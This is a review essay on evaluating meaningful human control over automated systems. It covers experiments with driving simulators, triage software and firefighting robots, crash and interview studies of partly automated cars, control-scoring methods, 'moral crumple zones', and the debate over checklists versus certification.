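After the last run, drivers described in their own words what had helped or hurt. One felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early. Another felt less responsible because the shared wheel forced her into certain moves. Some felt more responsible because they distrusted the system. Two coders marked whether each of 57 factors occurred in the answers, and they agreed on 38.

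Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was −0.20, worse than chance. This is partly an artefact of both coders marking more than 80% of the factors as present. Random marking at those rates would have produced about 72% agreement, and kappa is negative for anything below that. George and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives a moderate 0.54. They settled the disagreements by discussion and kept 47 factors. These are useful to a designer looking for ideas, but for a third of the original list, the coders had disagreed about whether the factor was present.

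### A recording that seemed to understand

The simulator's software followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. It used the same settings for every driver and did not learn from them. George and colleagues say that the car never truly understood the driver. Yet some drivers said the car had anticipated that they wanted to overtake, and drivers gave higher ratings for being understood when there was less steering conflict.

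This is the study's most important result for testing. Suppose one driver likes to pull out at the same point as the recorded path, and another prefers to wait two seconds longer. The first meets little resistance and feels understood, while the second has to fight the wheel, though the software is identical and represents neither of them. So the rating measured how well the driver happened to match the recording. It was meant to indicate compatible representations, but the machine had none for any driver.

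The conditional test for tracking would have revealed this. If the first driver had a carsick passenger and wanted to stay behind the slower car, the software would still pull out. She could hold it back by force, but it would not be responding to her reason.

The researchers conclude that designers may be able to make drivers feel understood by tuning the steering carefully, without any intelligence or adaptation. This is probably true, and a little alarming. They also suggest that manufacturers could submit the results of such evaluations when they seek approval for a vehicle. A manufacturer that softened its steering would score better on shared understanding even though its car responded to exactly the same things as before. George and colleagues recognise that drivers can feel in control without being in control, and a regulator would need to hold manufacturers to that distinction.

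### Three ways to share a triage ward

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, used experienced professionals in place of students. Seven health workers took part, four of them volunteers with experience of triage and three hospital staff. In a simulated pandemic, they had to send each patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The participants first sorted 16 patients alone, then tried three team designs.

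| Design | What the software did | What the participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Gave advice, survival chances and explanations, while the person decided | Adequate control and strong responsibility, in spite of time pressure |
| Dynamic allocation | Kept the routine cases and passed the moral dilemmas to the person, who could change the allocation | Faster work and a welcome option to overrule, but most found it hard to keep an overview |
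| Supervised autonomy | Decided everything, following values the person had stated beforehand | Discomfort, little sense of responsibility, and no feeling of being part of a team |

Three of the seven preferred decision support, and two more wanted to combine it with dynamic allocation. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that participants felt in control when they quickly noticed the consequences of their choices, and felt less control and responsibility when the consequences appeared much later.

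The experiment can't establish the last part of that conclusion, because the designs differed both in how much the software decided and in how late the person's influence took effect. Everyone also tried them in the same order, ending with the most autonomous, so fatigue and practice may have affected the results. Average agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" was 4.58 out of 5 with decision support and 4.16 with dynamic allocation, but only seven people took part. Technical problems kept one of them from trying the second design at all, yet the paper divides opinions on that design between five experts and "the other two", which makes seven. The researchers present the study as a first exploration, and the interviews are its most useful part.

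Participants reported adequate control, but the interviews showed that many took disagreement with the software's advice as a sign to change their decision. They believed the advice reflected what doctors generally do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best", and another ignored the explanations for the same reason. In fact, the researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten people without medical expertise, who had sorted the patients as if beds were unlimited.

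The explanations could have helped them notice, but hardly anyone had time to read them. One participant supervising the autonomous software said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. According to *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), team designs like these support meaningful human control but don't guarantee it, because people also have to know enough about the situation when they exercise control.

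The autonomous design shows that stated values can capture little of a person's judgement. Before the task, each participant could choose to prioritise patients by age, profession, gender and family situation. The software gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each priority. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care.

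Suppose a nurse gives priority to people over 60 and to people with children. A 65-year-old mother with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. A childless man of 45 with severe symptoms scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5. Both qualify, but there is only one bed. Under dynamic allocation, the software passes both patients to the nurse. Under supervised autonomy, it gives the bed to whichever patient comes first, although the nurse never said that the order should matter and can't overrule the result.

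### Who decides in a simulated fire

The firefighting experiment in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) is much larger and tests dynamic allocation more closely. Its 72 participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and 51 were between 25 and 34. Each participant supervised two simulated robots in turn as each robot searched a burning building of 14 offices for victims. Both robots predicted the moral sensitivity of decisions on a scale from 0 to 6 and followed the allocation rule for rescue robots, which leaves the more morally sensitive decisions to the person. Participants could take over a decision from the robot or hand one to it at any time.

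The researchers derived the predictions from a survey of 54 people, using features that firefighters in Rotterdam considered important. For the decision whether to send in firefighters to rescue a victim, the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D,

where R is the number of minutes the building can withstand the fire, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, M is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

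The two robots differed only in the threshold above which they handed a decision to the person. The threshold was 3.5 for the less autonomous robot and 5.0 for the more autonomous one, so the less autonomous robot would hand over the rescue decision above and the more autonomous one would keep it. The survey also asked how comfortable people would be if a robot decided. Average comfort turned negative at about 4.2, so Verhagen and colleagues treated that as the appropriate threshold. By that standard, a participant with the more autonomous robot should have taken the rescue decision back.

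Participants intervened in only 27% of the cases that called for it. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points, so some people probably intervened often and many hardly ever. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one passed 71% of decisions to them and the other passed 19%. Nearly half the participants could apparently lose most of their decisions to a machine without realising it.

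The researchers used Calvert's cascade approach to calculate a control score for each participant. The score was the lowest of five components: ratings of control, ratings of moral responsibility, quiz answers about the situation, quiz answers about the robot, and the share of correct interventions. The average score was 50.6% with the less autonomous robot and 46.9% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference.

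Some of that difference may come from the scoring. A participant who never touches the controls gets full marks for interventions with the less autonomous robot, because only unnecessary or inappropriate changes count as errors. With the more autonomous robot, the same participant loses marks for every decision between 4.2 and 5.0 that she leaves alone. Interventions were the lowest component in 1% of scores with the less autonomous robot and 19% with the other. A designer could defend this scoring because a robot that asks for help is easier to control than one that people must interrupt, but the score would then depend more on the robot's threshold than on what the person can do.

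The type of explanation the robots gave mattered less. Some participants saw only the predicted sensitivity, some also saw how much each feature had contributed to it, and some saw the possible consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robots, especially the more sensitive ones, although the overall association was weak. The explanations had no detectable effect on trust or the control score.

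Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous robot. Participants agreed more with the less autonomous robot and trusted it more on moral matters. However, when asked directly, 22 people said they preferred it. They were most of those who had noticed the difference between the robots, but less than a third of the sample. Most participants rescued every victim, and the number rescued didn't detectably differ between the robots. The experiment therefore can't show whether a higher control score leads to better results.

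### Ratings, behaviour and responsibility

| Experiment | Felt control | Behaviour or performance | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | One rating after each run | Reaction time, steering, smallest time to collision | One rating of feeling responsible |
| Triage | Interviews, thinking aloud, eight statements | The participants' own view of whether their decisions fitted the guidelines and their values | Felt responsibility for the patients |
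| Firefighting | Seven statements | Interventions, quiz answers, victims rescued | Ratings of one's own and the robot's responsibility |

In all three experiments, participants judged their own responsibility. Nobody asked an outsider, such as the motorcyclist or a patient's family, whether it would be fair to hold the participants responsible. The drivers gave fairly high ratings in both modes, which George and colleagues attribute to the instructions given beforehand. If a sentence in the instructions is enough to make people feel responsible for a car that repeatedly steers toward motorcycles, that feeling isn't much evidence that they can prevent a crash. The ratings are more relevant to the forward link, which concerns awareness, because they measure awareness more directly than control.

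The researchers also disagree about the role of feeling in control. George and colleagues treat it as a perception that may or may not match the facts. Van der Waa and colleagues treat it as one of three components of meaningful human control, along with behaviour that complies with ethical guidelines and with the person's moral values. They would accept a system that acts entirely by itself as long as its behaviour complies with both and people feel in control of it. This leaves out whether the behaviour would change if the person's values did. A nurse could feel in control after watching the autonomous software make 16 decisions she agrees with, even if she had no way to stop it from making the next one.

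### An experiment on control itself

To test whether a person actually has control, researchers need to know what would have happened without that person. In the Delft simulator they do know, because the software's path leads into the motorcycle. If the car avoids a collision, it is because of the driver. The eight measures did not include a count of collisions. With one, the researchers could separately vary how much the driver's steering moves the car and how smooth the wheel feels. The results in this table are invented, and the average control rating is in brackets.

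| | Smooth wheel | Stiff wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Steering has its full effect | 90% of collisions avoided (8.1) | 88% avoided (5.2) |
| Steering has a reduced effect | 61% avoided (7.8) | 58% avoided (5.0) |

Such results would mean that the ratings depended on how the wheel felt, while collisions depended on the driver's real influence. The questionnaire would then be a poor proxy for control, however carefully worded. If the ratings instead fell as drivers avoided fewer collisions, testers could use them to estimate actual control in similar cars when staging a near-crash is impractical.

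The researchers could also change the driver's goal by telling her, before some runs, to stay behind slower traffic for a passenger's sake. They could then record whether the software's own steering changes before she applies any force. A car that merely yields when she pushes is under her control in a limited sense, while one that detects her reason and stops trying to overtake also tracks that reason.

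Each driver should experience only one failure, at a time she can't predict, so the experiment needs many drivers. The researchers would need about 60 at each level of steering effect, or 120 in total, to have a good chance of telling a 90% success rate from a 70% one. The Delft study observed 192 failures with only 24 people by putting one in every automated run. That choice is understandable, but it means the study measured drivers who were expecting a failure.

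The triage task would be easier to adapt. The researchers could give advice that clearly breaks the medical guidelines for four of the 16 patients, and tell half the participants that the advice comes from doctors and the other half that it comes from laypeople. The number of these errors that each group rejects would show how much its members still used their own judgement. In the firefighting task, the simplest addition would be to pause the game and ask participants who made the last three decisions, since those who don't know that the robot made them can't take back control of the next one.

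## What systems in use show about control

The experimenters planned the software failure in the driving simulator, but failures on public roads are unplanned and can kill people. Researchers, mostly at Delft University of Technology, have therefore also looked for evidence about control in crash reports, expert ratings and interviews with drivers. Most of this work concerns cars at SAE Level 2, in which the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary.

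### Three crashes

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, applied the tracking and tracing conditions to three well-publicised crashes. In 2016, a Tesla crashed into a lorry. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, causing minor injuries to the Tesla's driver.

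The Tempe case has the clearest timeline. The car's system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that the car had to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking, and the system wasn't designed to warn the driver, who was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact.

Calvert and colleagues concluded that none of the three cars was under meaningful human control. The cars failed the tracking condition because they didn't brake suitably, although moral, social and legal reasons called for it. They assessed the tracing condition separately for drivers and designers. Drivers could be expected to know that they might be held responsible, but research on monitoring suggests that people who only watch a machine lose awareness of the situation and react slowly. The designers knew the limits of their systems, since the manuals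 describe them, but their companies had mostly used disclaimers to avoid blame. Calvert and colleagues took this as a sign that the designers didn't fully recognise their responsibility.

Disclaimers support only a weak inference, since a company may write one precisely because it knows that people could blame it. The disabled emergency brakes are better evidence about Uber, because somebody decided to disable them and an investigator could ask that person what they had expected the driver to do. Calvert and colleagues list the disabled brakes as a probable cause in their table, but in the text they attribute the crash to software that detected the pedestrian and ignored her as an anomaly. Who should answer for the death depends partly on whether the cause was the decision to disable the brakes or a fault in perception.

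There is less evidence about the California crash. No official report existed yet, so the analysis relies on police statements in the media and lists the driver's state and actions as unknown. Its conclusion about this driver therefore rests mainly on what is true of drivers in general.

They also extend the conclusion to all cars at SAE Levels 1 to 3, which three crashes can't support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of car overlooks an obstacle 10,000 times in a year and the driver brakes in time in all but ten cases. A study based on police reports would cover only the ten crashes, so it would find that the driver failed every time and miss the 9,990 cases in which the driver braked in time.

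Crashes are still useful evidence. One crash is enough to refute a claim that the driver will always be able to step in, and an official investigation can establish the timing of events to within a fraction of a second. Calvert and colleagues also say that a crash doesn't necessarily mean control was lost, and that manual drivers might not have prevented these three either.

### A score that passes down a chain

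The cascade score is an attempt to quantify the tracing condition, and Verhagen and colleagues adapted it for firefighting robots. It builds on *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), which divides an automated driving system into vehicle and driver components so that people can trace who controls what. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) explains how to calculate the score.

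Raters score each person involved on a six-point scale for the four aspects in the table below. For each aspect, only the highest score counts. The raters then work down the aspects, and at each step they keep the lower of the new score and the one carried over from above. If s(i, k) is the score of person i on aspect k, the result after aspect k is

c(k) = min( c(k − 1), maxᵢ s(i, k) ),

and the result after the last aspect is the score for tracing as a whole. It is simply the lowest of the four highest scores, so the order of the aspects doesn't affect it. The order only affects where in the chain the drop appears.

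The following ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, are invented for a partly automated car on an ordinary trip. The ratings for the last two aspects follow the crash analysis, in which drivers understood their responsibility but not the system, while designers understood the system but not their responsibility.

| Aspect | Driver | Designer | Highest | Passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exerts operational control | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
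| Is involved | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Can understand and use the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Understands their moral responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The car scores 3 out of 5, although neither person comes close to satisfying the tracing condition. Each has only half of the understanding the condition requires, like the weapon programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. The score doesn't reflect this gap because it counts only the person who does best on each aspect.

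Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that one person's perfect performance on an aspect may already guarantee control. That makes sense for braking, where one foot on the pedal is enough, but not for understanding, because a designer's knowledge doesn't help a driver with two seconds to react. The raters could instead take each person's lowest score and use the highest of these. In the example, the driver and the designer each get 1, so the car scores 1. This score can never be higher than the cascade score.

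Counting only people's scores also causes trouble for driverless cars. Nobody operates such a car, so it would score low on the first aspect and therefore overall, unless the raters credit a remote person with operating it. Yet according to the theory behind the score, people can have meaningful control without operating anything.

The result also depends heavily on the raters. In the example, a rater who thinks that a driver with idle hands has hardly any operational control might give a 1 instead of a 3, which would lower the final score from 3 to 1. That rating would be easy to defend, since Calvert and colleagues judged that the drivers in the three crashes had no operational control. Raising the designer's moral understanding from 1 to 4, however, would not change the final score. When they explain the cascade, Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the evaluation subjective and give no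 measure of how much raters agree. They expect policymakers and engineers to use it, and these two groups could easily differ on what counts as understanding a car. Before anyone relies on the score, several people from each group should rate the same cars independently and publish the spread of their scores.

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety for consumers, used a similar cap in version 1.0 of its protocol for assisted driving. A car's score for vehicle assistance could count for no more than its score for driver engagement. A car with 90 points for assistance, 50 for engagement and 75 for safety backup would get 50 + 75 = 125 points and the grade "moderate". Without the cap, it would get 165 points and the grade "very good". The engagement score covered consumer information, the display of the system's status, driver monitoring and how well the car shares the driving.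 These are mostly properties of the car, which testers can examine more consistently than a driver's moral understanding.

### What Tesla users said

Interviews can cover the ordinary trips that crash reports leave out. Researchers interviewed 103 people in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta programme, which gave them early access to driver-assistance software that requires constant supervision. They recruited participants through social media groups for Tesla enthusiasts and through referrals, so the sample probably underrepresents people who gave up the software after a fright.

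*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) used 99 of these interviews to compare tracking with feelings of safety and trust. A program searched the transcripts for passages where a word about a driving task, such as "brake", appeared within about 20 words of a term such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then classified each passage by whether the car had done what the driver expected. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

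| What the driver reported | Car met the expectation | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

The 37 to 0 result is weaker evidence than it looks that poor tracking makes people feel unsafe, because the judgements about tracking and safety both come from the same few sentences. People usually explain why they felt unsafe by describing what the car did wrong, so a passage about feeling unsafe will almost always contain an unmet expectation. The researchers would need a separate record of what the car did, such as its driving data, to find out whether cars ever fail to meet the expectations of people who feel safe and don't mention it.

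The 13 cases in which people felt safe although the car had not met their expectations are more informative. One driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast, and had never felt unsafe. Suryana and colleagues count these cases as failures of tracking, which is right if the system is only the car. But the original theory treats the car and driver together as the system, and that system did respond to the driver's reasons, because the driver corrected the car. These two drivers may have had better control than somebody whose car had never surprised them.

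Other classifications depend on which reason the researchers chose. One driver described the car moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers classified this as not tracked. The move went against the driver's immediate judgement but served the more distal reason of getting there sooner. Another driver liked that the car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, when people often stop after a few blinks, and the researchers classified this as not tracked too. They don't describe having a second person classify the passages independently, so it is hard to tell how many of the 125 entries another person would classify the same way. In the simulator study, two coders disagreed about a third of the factors they looked for.

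### Whose expectations count

The interviews also bear on responsibility. An article included as a chapter of *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) assesses tracking and tracing in all 103 interviews and concludes that Tesla's systems don't fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. Tracking fell short when the technology reached its limits, for instance in bad weather or on poor roads. Tracing suffered because drivers didn't consistently follow the safety rules, and it varied with their confidence and driving mode. An earlier analysis of the interviews found drivers behaving like passengers and, in extreme cases, sleeping at the wheel.

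These findings are more useful than the overall verdict. One proposition that Suryana defended with the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If so, every car falls short of full control, and the verdict on Tesla's cars is not very informative. Suryana accepts that the result was foreseeable, since the design makes the driver formally responsible while keeping the software's reasoning opaque. The interviews show how this arrangement breaks down. Drivers know that they have to supervise, but their attention slips as they come to trust the car.

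For tracking, the article replaces "reasons" with "expectations" and considers only the driver's. This makes interviews easier to analyse, but a driver's expectations may be bad reasons. In an example from Calvert and colleagues, a driver in a hurry wants to ignore a stop sign, and one would hope that the car stops anyway. The car would then be responding to the legislature's reasons instead of the driver's. Researchers would record this as a failure if they interviewed the driver, but as a success if they interviewed a pedestrian at the junction. Suryana recommends also studying the reasons of manufacturers and other road users.

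Another of Suryana's propositions is that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is true, that feeling is a poor design goal, because the easiest way to produce it is to make the car frightening. Measuring whether drivers are watching the road would be safer.

Part of the problem arises before anyone drives the car. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that buyers understand the assistance features. This is a gap in what the paper calls active responsibility, the duty to make things go well, as opposed to blame afterwards. The examiners didn't think training was the answer, because supervising automation takes extensive practice and personal qualities that not everybody has. They thought it shouldn't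 be a key task for drivers. The group was small, but examiners see how ordinary drivers cope, whereas the owners in the interviews were mostly enthusiasts.

### The cases where somebody stepped in

Interviews and crash reports both miss most of the times when a person corrected the machine and nothing bad happened. A log of interventions would include them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* criticises crash analyses for missing the interaction as it happens, and the interviews for using questions that were not designed to measure control. A log avoids both problems, but people still have to interpret its entries.

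This is easier to see in the hiring system, where a recruiter's reversals correspond to a driver's interventions. Suppose two recruiters each reverse 3% of the software's results. The first spends between one and nine minutes on a file, takes longest over applicants near the pass mark, and makes most of her reversals there. The second spends about 40 seconds on every file, and his reversals are scattered. Their reversal rates are the same, but only the first recruiter spends more time on harder cases, as she would if she were weighing them.

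The log would help with some of the four properties more than others. The times help indicate whether each recruiter had the ability to judge, and the names on each reversal provide the backward link. Reversals that cluster where the software is known to make mistakes would suggest that the recruiter understands it. But both logs could look normal even if the employer should never have used the software for this vacancy. Nor could anyone tell from the log whether the second recruiter felt answerable for the applicants he dealt with in 40 seconds. Suryana reaches a similar conclusion about cars, that data on behaviour can capture aspects of tracking in particular events but nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone.

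## Whether checklists empty the idea of its content

The recruiter who spends 40 seconds on every file would probably pass a checklist for human control. He looks at each result, can reverse it, and has sometimes done so, according to the log. An auditor could tick all three items without learning whether he weighs the evidence before deciding.

The main worry about turning meaningful human control into a list of requirements is that staff can satisfy the items and forget what they were for. An employer may stop asking whether software should score applicants' faces at all, because the form only requires somebody to approve the scoring. And if the software wrongly rejects an applicant, the completed form shows that a trained recruiter had the final say, so the recruiter gets the blame. A bad list could then be worse than none, because it makes it easier for the employer to claim that the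 recruiter was in control.

Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons have discussed this problem as "nominal human control". In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Boardman and McNeish use the term for systems that include people mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb blame. The people in such systems have too little time, understanding or influence to affect what the systems do, so they can't be responsible for their actions.

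### Who absorbs the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can protect the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, she takes the blame even though she had limited control over it, and the technology still looks faultless.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor vessel, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading.

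An earlier event at the plant is more relevant to checklists. Two days before the accident, workers carrying out a routine safety test accidentally disabled the emergency cooling system by leaving a valve closed. It later emerged that their instructions for testing the valves and documenting the tests cut corners and saved money.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. No certificate covered how the pilots and the software would manage the handover, even though people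 handle such handovers badly.

The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had enough time and knowledge to correct it. But the case shows that if a standard tests the machine and takes the person's ability to do their part for granted, every joint failure will count as the person's.

Some automated systems fail without producing a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Elish suggests two reasons why the press blamed the computer and not the technicians. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer. A checklist could remove the first of these protections. If the recruiter has signed a form saying he reviewed each result, he looks like someone who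 could have noticed the error, even if he had only 40 seconds.

Elish studied how Americans perceived a few famous accidents, not who was legally liable, so the cases can't show how often this happens. The experiment in which people blamed inattentive drivers almost regardless of their ability is consistent with these findings, but it used invented crashes.

### One list for several purposes

Some philosophers object that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings for any one list. The "human" could be the recruiter, the engineer who built the model, the applicant, or a government deciding whether employers may use such software. The "control" could be over the training data, the recordings or the final decision. Most checklists cover an operator who reviews results, and readers can easily assume that they cover the rest. No item about the recruiter would help an applicant like Amina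 find out what the software looks for, so she has little control over how she presents herself.

People also want human control for different reasons, and these call for different arrangements. For the hiring system, they could look like this.

| Why the firm wants human control | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | A person at whichever stage she improves the results, which might turn out to be none |
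| Someone to answer for the results | A clear assignment of responsibility to a person who understands the system well enough |
| Respect for applicants | A person who decides each rejection herself, even if the software is more accurate |
| Applicants' consent | An explanation that applicants can follow and a way to contest the result |
| Public trust in the firm | Possibly only the appearance of control |

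A form that asks "Does a person review each result?" serves the last purpose best, but a firm that ticks the box may believe it has served the others too.

This objection is strong against a generic list that many industries share, but much weaker against a list that a firm writes for itself. The firm could state its purpose at the top and drop the items that don't serve it. If it wants fewer mistakes and testing shows that the recruiter's reversals make the results worse, it should take her out of the decision. If it wants to respect applicants, it should keep her in and accept some mistakes, a choice that a single item about human review would hide.

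### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks meaningful human control is the wrong thing to demand. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she calls it ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". One of her examples is from 1994, when American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People made the decisions throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors. In her view, giving people life-and-death decisions under time pressure, with too much information to absorb, is very far from meaningful control.

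Cummings would replace human control with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior decision-makers would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's design would have to pass rigorous tests showing that it identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end the rule that protects American weapon manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. Cummings suggests that it could be more ethical for a commander to launch a certified autonomous weapon where people are prone to error and unlikely to exercise real control.

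Part of this disagreement is about words. Cummings describes choosing targets in advance as the most meaningful form of human control, which is close to Ekelhof's view that a military organisation controls its attacks through planning. Both doubt that the person who releases the weapon has much control.

Certification can also become hollow. The autopilot on Flight 447 was certified, and so was the target in Belgrade in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy and killed three journalists. Planners had the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the error. Cummings counts this as a mistake at the strategic level, with a clear line of accountability, but it is also a case in which human approval of a target meant little.

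Cummings concedes that nobody had worked out how to certify systems that reason from probabilities, because engineers couldn't predict when such systems would make mistakes. Deveraux (2026) still makes certification one of the pillars of a framework for using lethal autonomous weapons.

### What nobody can do without a list

If an employer promises "meaningful human control" and writes nothing else down, a recruiter given four hours to confirm 200 results has no good grounds for refusing, because nobody has defined what her confirmation means. If a written requirement gives her five minutes per application, she can point out that she has 72 seconds. Written requirements also let the employer turn down software that doesn't let her reverse a rejection, and let an auditor find that the firm broke its own rules.

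Boardman and McNeish want written requirements for similar reasons. Engineers design to them, and customers use them to decide whether to accept a system. Their paper presents sample requirements from a NATO research group, based on six aspects of control: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. One sample requirement is that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable.

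A project could fill in a checklist badly. The hiring vendor could write "72 seconds" in the brackets, and the system would pass. But the recruiter, a trade union or a rejected applicant could then challenge the written number much more easily than a vague promise, which is the best argument for checklists.

Others see an advantage in keeping the phrase open. Roff and Moyes (2016) treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs collective definition, and describe meaningful human control as "a space for discussion and negotiation". This suits diplomats from states that agree in broad terms but not in detail, but it doesn't help a recruiter who has to start work before the details are settled. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, agree that the content is far from settled, even among people who support the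 requirement, but they treat the phrase as a placeholder and try to specify its content.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are somewhere in between. They say their properties are not yes-or-no checks, ask for a close study of each setting, and warn against making people scapegoats. They also argue that nobody can specify every interaction in advance, so designers should create conditions in which people and software tend to work together well. But they hope a common set of properties will inform top-down regulation as well as practice. A regulator inspecting thousands of firms will want a standard form, which is most likely to leave out the close study of each setting.

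### What happened in operating theatres

Surgeons have much better evidence about checklists than AI developers do. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff had to confirm, for instance, the patient's identity before the first cut and the instrument count before the patient left the room. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied after it, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

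Ontario then asked its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. With that many operations, the study would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths.

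Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the Ontario hospitals, which reported near-complete compliance but almost no improvement, had probably not really used the checklist. This fits the worry about hollow lists. In the 2009 study, where observers checked what staff did, there was a large improvement even though teams carried out all six of the measured safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%.

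The two studies don't prove that box-ticking caused the Ontario result, because they can't separate it from other explanations. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes at the time may have caused some of the improvement. Ontario's patients had fewer recorded complications at the start, which left less room to improve. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change how they worked.

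The success of surgical checklists is little reason to expect a checklist for human control to work in hiring. A surgical checklist reminds people to do things already known to help, such as giving antibiotics on time, and a hospital knows within a month whether a patient has died. The employer's list contains items like "the recruiter understands the scores", which describe a state of mind, and the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The list could still fail in the way Leape described, because a recruiter can tick off a skipped or rushed step as easily as a surgeon can.

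Researchers have mostly asked AI practitioners what they want from a checklist. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that it could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals already pushing for fairness. They also thought its effect would depend on the organisation's culture. They didn't test whether teams that used the list built fairer systems. Still, the finding about individuals supports the case for lists, since a lone engineer who objects to a launch has a stronger position if the company's form requires an answer.

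### Items that are harder to fake

One remedy is to require a reason for each item instead of a tick. A manager can tick "sufficient time" with hardly any thought, but if he has to explain how a recruiter can judge a ten-minute recording in 72 seconds, he will probably see the problem. If he doesn't, others can see it in his explanation. Reasons can become routine too, so an auditor should look for forms on which every reason is the same. The closest thing to a test of this remedy is an experiment on decisions, not checklists, that Margondai and colleagues describe. In it, people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first.

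Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human*, goes further and offers people who create with generative AI a set of questions to ask themselves. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether the person's own reasons, including ones that form along the way, shape the work. Neither the amount of manual work nor the final choice settles the matter, since a person can enter many prompts and pick the final version while working mostly within the options the software provided. People have little reason to fake their answers to private questions like these, because nobody else checks them. But that also means a rejected applicant couldn't rely on the recruiter's answers.

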